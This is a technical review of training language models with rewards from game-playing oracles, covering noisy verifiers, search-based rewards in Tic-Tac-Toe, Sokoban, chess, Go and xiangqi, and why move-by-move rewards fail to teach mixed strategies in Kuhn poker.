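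- Plesner and colleagues trained models on programming tasks. Flipping the rewards of up to 15 percent of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping just 10 percent of individual responses cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points from independent flips. They trained without the usual clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

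These results support J = 0 as the point where learning from random noise stops being possible, but not the stronger claim that every positive J is safe. Llama collapsed with J well above zero, presumably because large random updates damaged it in ways that a two-action model does not represent.

GRPO compares responses within a group, which may explain why flipping individual rewards does more harm than flipping the rewards of whole groups. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group changes eight zeros into eight ones, and every advantage is still zero. Flipping the reward of just one response gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.65.

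The Sokoban test flipped labels individually. When all four candidates are legal but none is a best move, exact labels are identical and produce no update. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the four labels differ 59 percent of the time, and the model trains on noise. With 40 percent flipped, this happens 84 percent of the time. A weak model often produces four bad candidates, so noise would drive many of its updates.

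### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on the question or the response, for example on the answer's format. A model can learn to produce or avoid the responses that cause systematic errors, but not random ones, so the rate of systematic errors may change during training.

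One study trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. The exact answer is always known, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect verifier and measure the effect. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning and had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the verifier rejected correct answers written in a particular mathematical format. The models first stopped using the format, then learned the arithmetic normally.

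Systematically accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. In one test, the verifier rewarded any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost all responses earned the same reward. Learning then stalled below the level of the clean run. When the verifier instead rewarded any response containing a chosen word, the result ranged from a similar stall to near-total collapse, depending on the word. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

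Rejecting one answer format, which did no harm, is like rewarding only one of several equally good moves. The model can learn to play the rewarded move and lose nothing. The stalled runs are closer to what might happen if an oracle had a wide tolerance and accepted every move whose estimated value was near the best. The model would learn to avoid blunders, but after that almost every move would earn the same reward, leaving no training signal for further improvement. Neither comparison has been tested directly in a game.

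A search oracle makes both random and systematic errors. If the search runs afresh for each query, its sampling error varies between queries and behaves much like random noise. Random play in the simulations introduces a systematic bias, so a small search will repeatedly overrate the same move.

Even repeated errors don't necessarily teach a model bad play if they follow no pattern. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, every response to a flipped question was labelled wrongly, yet the Qwen model learned well from the remaining 60 percent of questions. What a model learns from correctly labelled questions carries over to the others. Weak search is more likely to make mistakes that share a pattern, such as overrating a direct threat that has a simple defence, and a model can learn that pattern.

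### A possible explanation for the N = 100 result

Two Tic-Tac-Toe positions, worked out here for illustration, show how a small search could weaken the reward in one position and reverse it in the other. Both calculations assume a search that only averages the results of random games, so a real tree search would have different error rates.

In the first position, O replies to an opening in the centre. Corners draw and edges lose, but an oracle using 100 random games ranks an edge first about one time in five. Each corner therefore earns the reward about 20 percent of the time and each edge about 5 percent. This difference of 0.15 is a weak signal, but it favours the good moves, so a model trained over many games would still learn to play a corner.

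In the second position, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move:

```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

Here O draws by playing any of the four edges and loses by playing either corner. A corner gives O two in a row on the other diagonal, but X blocks in the last corner and threatens two lines at once, and O can stop only one. A random player finds this block only one time in five, so under random play the losing corner averages +0.17 for O, compared with +0.10 for the drawing edge.

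With 100 simulations, a losing corner scores highest about 43 percent of the time. Each corner earns the reward about 22 percent of the time and each edge about 14 percent, so the difference (edge minus corner) is −0.08. Training on this reward would gradually teach the model to play the losing move. More random games would worsen the problem, because they measure the wrong quantity more precisely. With 1,000 games, a corner would score highest about two thirds of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

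A tree search can overcome this problem. After X's block does well in a few simulations, the search tries it more often, and the estimate for the corner falls. Ten thousand simulations are ample for this, but 100 allow only about 17 for each of O's six moves, and those are split again among X's five replies.

If enough of the model's positions resembled the second one, that would explain why training with N = 100 made it play worse and why its play recovered with the larger search budget of N = 1,000. It would also explain why flipping 40 percent of the labels in Sokoban did less harm than a small search did in Tic-Tac-Toe.

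But this explanation is unproven. The two experiments also differ in the game, the training method and the number of rewarded moves, and these differences could explain the results too. Random noise might also be enough to cause the decline without any reversal, and the fall in the reasoning average gives this alternative some support. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar loss in work by Cai and colleagues, where noise seems to have been enough. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on noisy rewards cut its score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

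Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough to test whether the reversal causes the damage. A complete table of its positions would show which moves are good, and running the search many times on each position the model reached would give the TPR and FPR there. If TPR − FPR were negative in many common positions at N = 100 and in few at N = 1,000, the reversal would be a convincing cause. If it stayed positive almost everywhere, the damage would have to come from noise or the training method.

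## Can the trained model match or surpass its oracle?

A model rewarded only for agreeing with its oracle gets no extra reward for playing better than the oracle. Researchers have found several ways around this limit, most of which reward the model for something besides agreement on single moves. But many language models stop improving long before they match their oracle. In one chess study, the network that supplied the reward solves 95 percent of puzzles, while the language models trained with that reward levelled off at 25 to 30 percent.

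### Why agreement sets a ceiling

VPR rewards each move separately, giving at most +1, and only moves in the oracle action set earn that. A policy that earns +1 in every position therefore plays like the oracle, except that it may choose differently among moves the oracle rates as equal. If the model finds a winning sacrifice that the oracle's search missed, that move earns 0 even when the model goes on to win the game.

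This argument assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer in the same position, but a search based on random simulations may give different answers. The model's rewards then average over many searches, so the policy with the highest average reward plays the move that the oracle rewards most often. This policy can be better or worse than the oracle, depending on the kind of errors the oracle makes.

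Training can average out an oracle's random errors, but it makes its systematic errors more frequent, as the two Tic-Tac-Toe positions from the previous section show. In the first, the weak oracle sometimes picks a losing edge but rewards each drawing corner more often, so the policy with the highest reward never makes the oracle's mistake. In the second, each losing corner earns the reward more often than any one drawing edge, so the policy with the highest reward always plays a losing corner, while the oracle does so less than half the time.

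### Adding a reward for winning

CAST rewards winning as well as progress, so a good move that the solver undervalues can still pay off. Wang and colleagues derive how the two rewards combine. They treat the solver as a teacher that picks action a in position s with probability π_Solver(a|s), favouring the actions it values most. They then look for the policy with the best winning chances after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the teacher. For a fixed set of positions, that policy is

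$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{Solver}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_{\text{task}}(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where A_task(s, a) is how far action a raises the model's chance of winning above its average in that position.

For example, suppose the solver gives move A a probability of 90 percent and move B 10 percent, but the model wins 40 percent of its games after A and 60 percent after B. If the model currently plays each move half the time, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. With β = 1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.81 and B a weight of 0.11, so the best policy plays B 12 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the weights are 0.12 and 0.74, so the best policy plays B 86 percent of the time. The two moves become equally likely at a β of about 0.09. As β grows, the best policy approaches the solver's probabilities.

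The formula does not describe CAST's objective exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that CAST's penalty is a cross-entropy, which does not keep the policy spread over several moves. The best policy under that penalty puts all its probability on one move. In the example, that move is A when β is above 0.09 and B when β is below it.

Under CAST's default settings, the solver has little influence over which move training favors in the long run. In the earlier four-move Sokoban example, the solver added 0.06 more to the advantage of a best move than to that of an idle one. If the model wins two games in eight, GRPO's advantage is 2.31 higher for a win than for a loss, so an idle move would need to raise the chance of winning by only about 2.6 percentage points to offset that 0.06. But detecting a difference that small would take more than 2,000 games with each move, so in practice the model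 may follow the solver even where the solver is wrong.

The models trained in CAST's experiments had little chance to surpass their oracle, because a solver can finish every Sokoban and Rush Hour test board. At the training difficulty, the models solved 77.0 percent of the Sokoban boards and 64.7 percent of the Rush Hour boards. Wang and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis to argue that, when the solver is nearly perfect, the model's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the game. If the model simply copies the solver, the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the length, so the shortfall could be 16 times as large in a game four times as long.

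### Letting the learner finish the game

An oracle can evaluate a move by playing it and then finishing the game itself. Choosing the move with the best result gives a policy at least as good as the oracle's own. For example, if the oracle opens badly but plays well afterwards, trying every opening this way would reveal a better one. But the results depend on how the oracle continues, so a sacrifice that wins only with a precise follow-up scores badly if the oracle doesn't play that follow-up, even if the learner has already mastered it.

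*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) tackles this problem with the algorithm LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). The learner builds an output, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, one decision at a time. At each point the learner reaches, LOLS tries every available action and completes the output. With probability β, the teacher makes all the remaining decisions; otherwise, the learner makes them. LOLS then compares the finished outputs with the correct answer and trains the learner to prefer the actions that led to the fewest errors. This β is unrelated to the β in CAST's formula.

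Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on a parsing task in which the learner links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They used an optimal teacher, a teacher that makes the right choice only when it is obvious, and a teacher that picks any legal action. The table shows the percentage of words linked correctly. In the middle column, the teacher finishes half of the outputs.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
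|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

LOLS did as well as relying on the teacher alone when the teacher was optimal, and much better when the teacher was worse. Even an arbitrary teacher hardly lowered its accuracy. The teacher plays no part in training in the last column, so the variation between 86.8 and 87.5 there is presumably due to chance. It is less clear why an arbitrary teacher would raise accuracy from 87.5 to 89.4.

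LOLS can surpass its teacher because it scores outputs against the correct answer, whether the teacher or the learner completes them. Chang and colleagues prove that the learned policy either substantially improves on the teacher, or is competitive with it and close to a local optimum, where changing any one decision would not help. The proof assumes that the learner can fit its training examples well. The teacher's quality affects how hard it is to reach a local optimum. From an arbitrary starting policy, a method that changes one decision at a time can need on the order of 2^T updates to reach one, where T is the number of decisions, or about a trillion updates for 40 decisions.

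The same idea could apply to language models in games. The play-out reward that Yuan and colleagues used as a baseline has the model finish games by itself, which corresponds to the last column. A mixed reward would have the solver finish some of them. This could help when the oracle is weak, but it wouldn't help in a game with an exact solver.

### Relying on the oracle less often

An oracle's values are usually estimates, and small errors in them can add up over a game. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, calculate how much harm they can do. Their learner tries to minimise a total cost with discount factor γ. The oracle's estimate of the cost-to-go is off by ε in every position. If the learner always picks the action with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated cost afterwards, its total cost can exceed the optimum by an amount of order

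$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

With γ = 0.99, this is 99ε. The proof constructs a task in which the oracle's small errors reverse the ranking of the actions, so the learner keeps choosing the wrong one.

Sun and colleagues reduce the damage by training the learner on the total over k steps:

$$c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} c_k + \gamma^k\,\hat V_{\text{end}} - \hat V_{\text{start}}$$

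Here c₁ to c_k are the actual costs of the k steps, and the two V̂ terms are the oracle's estimates for the positions after and before those steps. The learner now uses actual costs for the k steps and relies on the oracle only for what follows. The best policy by this measure is within order γ^kε/(1 − γ^k) of the optimum. The table gives the value of this expression for γ = 0.99, omitting constant factors that the theorem does not specify.

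| Steps k | Possible excess cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99ε |
| 5 | 19ε |
| 10 | 9.5ε |
| 50 | 1.5ε |

Training over ten steps cuts the possible loss to about a tenth, because the oracle's error in effect adds to the loss once every ten steps instead of at every step. Ten steps may not beat one in every task, because the figure for one step comes from an especially unfavourable example. In an easier task, a learner that looks only one step ahead may already play perfectly.

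A longer horizon also makes credit assignment harder, since each action's credit depends on several later ones. One step is enough if the oracle is exact, but if the oracle contains no useful information, the learner has to consider the whole episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. VPR and the solver part of CAST's reward use a single step, which suits their exact solvers but would be a poor choice for a weak oracle.

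Sun and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on tasks with continuous states and actions, using a value oracle learned from an expert's demonstrations. This version learned better policies than a one-step imitation method and needed less data than a strong reinforcement-learning baseline. The experiments did not involve language models.

The ceiling can also rise during training if the oracle improves with the learner, as in expert iteration. For a language model, this would mean running the model inside the search, which takes far more computation than querying an existing engine.

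### A strong chess teacher and weak students

Training against a perfect oracle doesn't guarantee a strong model. VPR's Sokoban model was trained against an exact solver and still failed on more than two thirds of its test boards. The gap between model and oracle is even larger in chess.

Hwang and colleagues trained three language models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on 19,200 positions from puzzles on the chess website Lichess. They compared the two rewards described earlier, the chess network's win probability (the dense reward) and a reward given only for the puzzle's listed solution (the sparse reward). They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training the models to output the solution without any reasoning.

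The dense reward generally gave the best results. With the sparse reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model failed to learn at all. Part of the problem may be that successes were too rare. If the model guesses among 30 legal moves, only about 24 percent of groups of eight answers will contain the solution. In the other groups, the sparse reward gives no signal about the move, whereas a dense reward usually does.

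The models fell far short of their oracle. None solved more than about 25 to 30 percent of the test puzzles, while the network that supplied the dense reward solves 95.4 percent. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60 to 80 percent.

To test whether the models lacked reasoning skills, Hwang and colleagues collected 1,000 analyses of chess positions from OpenAI's o3, a more advanced reasoning model. The analyses compared candidate moves and explained tactics and strategy. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model on these analyses before training with the dense reward. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but their puzzle scores levelled off at a similar point, and Llama's fell.

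Two further tests suggested that the models lacked basic chess knowledge. In one, a model received a position and one to five legal moves, and had to write out the resulting position. All six models tested, a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each, scored 0.0 percent. In the other, a model had to pick the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions scored 52.0 to 53.7 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

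Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models' pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, included too little chess. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. It works well in mathematics because pretraining text contains a lot of it, but it cannot provide the basic understanding of chess that the models lack.

The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Both tests used models before chess training, so they don't show what the trained models still lacked. The position test also requires a complete position in FEN, a compact notation that records the pieces, the side to move and other details. A single misplaced piece counts as a failure, so a model with partial knowledge of the board can still score zero. Teaching the same models more chess and then repeating the reinforcement learning would test the explanation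 directly. The models that plateaued were also fairly small, dated from 2024 and were trained on a small set of positions. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

The network that provides the dense reward itself learned from a search-based oracle. Ruoss and colleagues built it in 2024 as a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, but trained it on Stockfish's annotations instead of ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues report that its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, is 2299.

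The network has 270 million parameters, about one thirtieth as many as the Llama model, so a shortage of parameters alone can't explain the language models' plateau. The network was trained on about 780,000 times as many position-move pairs as the language models' training set contained. It also had a numerical target for every example, while GRPO could learn only from comparing eight sampled answers. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two advantages.

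The network still appears to be weaker than Stockfish, its oracle. A rating of 2299 would be close to master level on the human scale, although ratings from different pools of players are not strictly comparable. Stockfish is far stronger than Deep Blue, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to the survey of chess research in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026). The network has learned to reproduce much of Stockfish's evaluation of positions, but it cannot check those evaluations by calculating ahead.

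A language model can also learn to play respectable chess from enough data. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 without search after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games. They caution that such training can damage a model's ordinary writing, reducing its answers to fragments of chess notation.

### Go, with expert data first

Ma and colleagues taught their Go model, LoGos, a great deal about the game before reinforcement learning. They sampled more than 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, then had KataGo annotate each position with its ten most promising moves and their likely continuations and win rates. They used a template to turn these annotations into short written analyses, each with the player to move, a discussion of several candidate moves, and the chosen move with its win rate.

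Ma and colleagues mixed these analyses with 100,000 human comments on Go positions and with long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the mixture, then trained them with GRPO and the KataGo reward described earlier.

The evaluation used 1,000 positions annotated by KataGo and counted an answer as correct if it was one of KataGo's candidate moves. The baselines were versions of KataGo trained to imitate human players of different ranks.

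| Player | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3 |
| KataGo imitating a beginner (18 kyu) | 67.4 |
| KataGo imitating a mid-level player (1 dan) | 79.7 |
| KataGo imitating top amateurs and professionals (9 dan) | 87.8 |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1 |
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6 |

LoGos started reinforcement learning at around beginner level, with a score between 60 and 70 percent, so the KataGo reward added roughly 20 to 30 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays about as well as human professionals. The benchmark alone is weak evidence for this, because a move can be among KataGo's ten candidates and still be a serious mistake in a sharp position. Also, with 1,000 positions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so both versions of LoGos are effectively tied with the 9-dan imitation. Ma and colleagues also had LoGos play games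 against other models, including these imitations.

The benchmark also could not detect a model that had surpassed KataGo. Because it counts only KataGo's moves as correct, KataGo would score close to 100 percent, and a stronger player would lose points whenever it chose a good move that was not among them. Testing whether a model has surpassed its oracle requires full games between the two, or a judge stronger than the oracle.

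Ma and colleagues also applied the same reinforcement learning to general-purpose models with no prior Go training, a comparison the chess study lacked. The models improved but never reached the beginner's 67.4 percent. Those already trained on long reasoning examples levelled off even lower than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. This resembles the chess result, where o3's analyses did not raise the plateau, and supports the view that the models plateaued because they lacked knowledge of the game.

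When Ma and colleagues replaced the written analyses with the best move alone, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed below 50 percent even after reinforcement learning. The analyses also contained more information, such as KataGo's continuations, so this test does not show whether the format or the extra content made the difference. Training on the initial Go data twice instead of once raised the starting score but lowered the final one.

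The form of the reward had a smaller effect. LoGos learned under every version tested, including one that rewarded only KataGo's top move and one that rewarded each of the top three equally. Both did worse than a version that gave different rewards for several ranks, which agrees with the chess finding that models learn more from graded rewards than from rewards for a single right answer.

LoGos also had trouble keeping track of the board. It received each game as a list of moves, so it had to work out where every stone stood, and its accuracy fell as the list grew. Adding the current board to the prompt as a 19-by-19 grid of numbers largely fixed this, even after more than 200 moves. Some of its apparent weakness in strategy therefore came from difficulty reading the position.

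### Chinese chess, with mixed results

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Xiangqi-R1*, used a similar sequence for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first learned from 5.1 million positions, each paired with the move a player made there. When a game had a winner, they kept only the winner's moves. The model then learned from 52,900 examples with written analysis. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on 52,800 positions, using rewards from Pikafish, a xiangqi engine set to look 25 turns ahead.

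The model earned one point for a legal move, another if the move was good, and a third if it was Pikafish's best move. A move counted as good if its evaluation was within 100 centipawns (about the value of a pawn) of the best move's. The model could also earn a point for correctly assessing who was ahead and another for using the right format. The table gives results on 2,800 test positions. The last column is the percentage of positions in which the model made a legal move and correctly judged whether Red, Black or neither side was ahead.

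| Training completed | Legal | Good | Best | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moves only | 92.2 | 44.9 | 19.4 | not tested |
| Moves and analysis | 86.4 | 35.3 | 11.9 | 43.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.2 | 46.1 | 18.1 | 62.9 |

Learning to write an analysis made the model's moves worse. After reinforcement learning, it again chose good moves about as often as it had after learning only to copy players' moves. It found Pikafish's best move slightly less often than at that earlier stage, though the difference could be chance. The clearest benefits of reinforcement learning were fewer illegal moves and much better assessments.

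The final model is still far from its oracle. It misses Pikafish's best move more than 80 percent of the time, although in some positions another move may be almost as good. About 5 percent of its moves are illegal. If illegal moves occurred independently, the model would make at least one in about 86 percent of games that required 40 moves from it. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of single moves, which doesn't establish how strong the model would be over a whole game.

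### What separates the three results

All three studies used Qwen2.5 models and rewards based on a strong engine, but they differed in how much expert data the models were first trained on and how strict the test scoring was.

| Study | Expert data before reinforcement learning | Correct answer | Best result (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None, or 1,000 analyses by o3 | The puzzle's solution | 25–30 |
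| Go | Over 10 million annotated positions, 100,000 comments | Any of KataGo's candidates | 88.6 |
| Chinese chess | 5.1 million moves, 52,900 analyses | The engine's best move | 18.1 |

These percentages do not measure the models' relative strength, because a chess puzzle usually has one hard-to-see winning idea, whereas an ordinary Go position may have several acceptable moves. The chess models also received a list of legal moves. The Chinese chess model scored lower than the chess models by the strictest measure, despite its millions of examples.

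LoGos is therefore the best evidence that expert data can get a model past a plateau, mainly because Ma and colleagues trained models on the same game with and without that data. The Chinese chess study shows that a model quickly learns the rules and some useful moves from such data, but it doesn't show that the model comes near its engine's strength. Neither study shows a language model surpassing the engine used to train it.

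### What LoGos grasps about a position

A model may choose strong moves without understanding the position. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a strong move is not in itself evidence of planning, and that a plausible explanation may be wrong or have little to do with how the model chose the move. An evaluation of LoGos gives some support to this caution. Top amateur players reviewed 226 of its answers and judged 96.5 percent of the moves correct, but only about 55 percent of the explanations. They judged about 18 percent of the explanations wrong and the rest ambiguous.

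Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether a model based on LoGos could recognise atari, a basic feature of Go. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A move is atari if it leaves an opposing group with one liberty. If the opponent has to answer the threat, the move also keeps the initiative, which Go players call sente.

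The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of a single stone. A certain move creates atari in one position but not in the other, where the moved stone gives the threatened group an extra liberty. The model labelled this move correctly in both positions for only 14.6 percent of the pairs, and reported atari in both for 58.1 percent. Another move elsewhere on the board never created atari, and the model labelled that move correctly in both positions for 91.8 percent of the pairs.

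The model seems to have learned what an atari usually looks like without reliably counting liberties. When a move put a single group in atari, the model recognised it 69.8 percent of the time for groups of two stones, but only 58.0 percent for groups of five or more. Counting the liberties of a larger group requires following more connections and checking more neighbouring points.

The model's judgement of the moves was also unreliable. When the threat disappeared, the move became a serious mistake. KataGo estimated its average win rate at 4.6 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the best alternative. The model put one of these two moves above 50 percent and the other below in only 8.7 percent of cases, and in four fifths of those it preferred the mistake. It was much better at rejecting moves that were bad in both positions, ranking them correctly in 90 to 97 percent of the cases where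 its estimates fell on opposite sides of 50 percent.

These results may understate what the original LoGos can do. Chen, Deng and Paullada fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on Go terms, win rates and human commentary before testing it, and that training could have introduced some of the errors. Almost half of the win rates in their training data were below 1 percent or above 99 percent, which may explain why the model so often rated both moves as nearly certain wins or nearly certain losses. In the test, the model also had to give a label and a win rate for a given move, whereas LoGos originally learned to choose a move after analysing the position.

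## What changes when the game hides information?

In chess, Go and Sokoban, every position has at least one best move, and a deep enough search can find it. In poker, each player holds cards the other can't see, and the best strategy may be to choose randomly between two moves with particular probabilities. Rewarding single moves can't teach those probabilities, even with a perfect oracle. Ordinary tree search is a poor oracle for such games, no matter how long it runs.

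### Kuhn poker and its equilibrium

Kuhn poker is a two-player poker game played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, which gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. After a check, the second player can also check or bet one chip, in which case the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner therefore gains two chips if someone called a bet, and one chip otherwise.

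A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Kuhn poker has many equilibria, and this is one of them:

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets 1/3 of the time; otherwise checks, then folds to a bet | Folds to a bet; after a check, bets 1/3 of the time |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | Calls a bet 1/3 of the time; after a check, checks |
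| King | Bets | Calls a bet; after a check, bets |

Betting with the jack is a bluff, because the jack can win only if the other player folds. The right frequency depends on a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding costs one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. If the first player always bets the king and bets the jack with probability b, calling is worth

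$$\frac{2b - 2}{b + 1}$$

which equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3. If the first player bluffs less often, the second player should fold every queen. If the first player bluffs more often, the second player should call with every queen.

The second player's calls balance the first player's options in the same way. A first player who checks the jack always loses one chip. Betting the jack loses two chips against the king. Against the queen, it wins one chip two thirds of the time and loses two chips one third of the time, for an average of 0. The king and the queen are equally likely, so betting the jack is also worth −1. The two options must be worth the same, because if one action in an equilibrium mix were worth more than another, the player would do better by always choosing it.

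### Why move-by-move rewards miss the mix

With the jack, the oracle action set contains both betting and checking. A membership reward gives each action +1, and a value reward gives each −1. Either way, every response in the group scores the same, so GRPO makes no update and the model keeps the bluffing rate it had before training.

The next table shows what happens if the first player changes only that rate. The figures are average chips per game.

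| How often the jack bets | Against the equilibrium opponent | Against the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 1/3 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| 2/3 | −0.056 | −0.167 |
| Always | −0.056 | −0.278 |

The equilibrium opponent wins the same amount from all four players, but an opponent who knows each player's bluffing rate wins five times as much from the player who always bluffs as from the equilibrium player. Exploitability measures this weakness by how much a best-responding opponent can gain.

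A slightly inexact oracle would do more harm than a perfect one. If the solver's estimates were −1.00 for checking and −1.01 for betting, only checking would be in the oracle action set, and training would remove the bluff altogether. A value reward would have the same effect, because GRPO's normalisation magnifies even tiny differences in reward.

It doesn't help to reward the model for matching a move that the solver draws from its own mix. If the solver bets the jack one third of the time and the model bets it with probability p, the chance of a match is

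$$\frac{1}{3}\,p + \frac{2}{3}\,(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 0. In general, the average reward in a position is the sum of π(a|s) r(s, a) over the actions. This is linear in the probabilities, so a fixed reward for single moves can never make a mixture better than every pure choice.

Plain imitation avoids this problem because training a model to predict the solver's sampled moves maximises ⅓ ln p + ⅔ ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/3. Imitation can therefore teach the mix in poker, which a reward for agreement cannot. A reward for winning chips could also teach it if the opponent kept adapting, because bluffing would win fewer chips as the model did it more. But two players who keep adapting to each other may cycle through strategies without settling.

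### Why Minesweeper is easier

Minesweeper also hides information, but the mines don't respond to the player's habits, so a player who always chooses the same cell in the same position can't be exploited. Every position has at least one best move, and if there are several, it doesn't matter how often the player picks each one. A membership reward based on mine probabilities therefore works without randomisation.

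The oracle still loses some games because it sometimes has to guess. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on their test boards, it won 78.6 percent of games and uncovered an average of 96.9 percent of the safe cells. These figures imply that its lost games ended with an average of about three of the 20 safe cells still covered. Most losses therefore probably come from guesses near the end, when the revealed numbers don't determine where the last mines are.

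### Solving each deal separately

A common way to apply tree search to card games is to deal the unseen cards at random, search the resulting game as if all the cards were face up, and average the results over many deals. This can badly overvalue a move. Suppose a player may take 60 cents or guess which of two cups hides a dollar. In each imagined deal the dollar's location is given, so the search picks the right cup and values guessing at a full dollar. The real player doesn't know where the dollar is, so guessing is worth 50 cents on average and taking the 60 cents is better.

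Ian Frank and David Basin called this error "strategy fusion" in a 1998 study of computer bridge. The search combines strategies for different deals into one that the player can't follow, because the player can't tell the deals apart. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the dollar is visible in every one.

Frank and Basin described a second problem, non-locality, in which the value of a move depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards. In Kuhn poker, when a second player with the queen faces a bet, the opponent holds either the jack or the king. A search that treats the two deals as equally likely values calling at 0 and folding at −1, so it always calls. But an equilibrium player bets the king three times as often as the jack, so the bettor has the king 75 percent of the time, and calling is worth −1, the same as folding.

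### Exploitability and the search budget

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitable a tree search remains as its simulation budget grows. They ran the search 20 times in every situation a player could face, averaged its visit frequencies into a fixed strategy, and calculated the exact best response to it. Besides Kuhn poker, they tested Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card revealed after the first round. The table gives the number of chips a best-responding player gains, averaged over the two seats.

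| Strategy | Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 |
| Tree search, N = 20 | 0.297 | 2.112 |
| Tree search, N = 50 | 0.245 | 1.980 |
| Tree search, N = 100 | 0.222 | 1.870 |
| Tree search, N = 500 | 0.187 | 1.638 |
| Tree search, N = 1,000 | 0.170 | 1.517 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 |

With 50 times as many simulations, exploitability fell by 43 percent in Kuhn poker and 28 percent in Leduc. If exploitability came only from sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the budget, it would have fallen by about 86 percent. Even at N = 1,000, the search is more exploitable in Kuhn poker than a player who always bluffs with the jack but otherwise follows the equilibrium, which would give an exploitability of 0.111.

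Li and colleagues attribute the gap to strategy fusion, non-locality, and a tendency for visits to concentrate on a single action as the budget grows. Strategy fusion may matter less than the other two, because their search pools statistics across deals that look the same to the player, which should prevent the mistake in the cup example.

Improving the search itself helped more than increasing its budget. Li and colleagues had a language model write new search programs, whose average exploitability at N = 1,000 was 0.124 in Kuhn poker and 0.952 in Leduc. Adding written rules for estimating hands and choosing moves lowered exploitability in Leduc to 0.907, but this difference is within the variation between runs. When the program also inferred the hidden cards from the opponent's actions, exploitability rose to 1.207. Such inferences help against the opponents used during development, but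 a best-responding opponent can mislead the program by acting differently.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR, or counterfactual regret minimisation, is the standard way to approximate a poker equilibrium. It considers the whole game instead of one deal at a time. The algorithm plays both sides and keeps a running total, called the regret, for each action in each situation that a player can tell apart. After round t, the regret of action a becomes

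$$r_t(a) = r_{t-1}(a) + u(a, \sigma_t) - u(\sigma_t)$$

where u(σ_t) is what the player earns with the current strategies σ_t, and u(a, σ_t) is what the player would earn by choosing a in this situation and leaving everything else unchanged. The full algorithm weights each difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to the situation.

In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. If betting with the jack has a regret of 2 and checking has a regret of 4, the player bets with it one third of the time. Suppose the player bluffs too often with the jack. This raises the regret of calling with the queen, so the opponent calls more and bluffing becomes less profitable. The strategies may swing from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium in two-player games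 where one player's gain is the other's loss.

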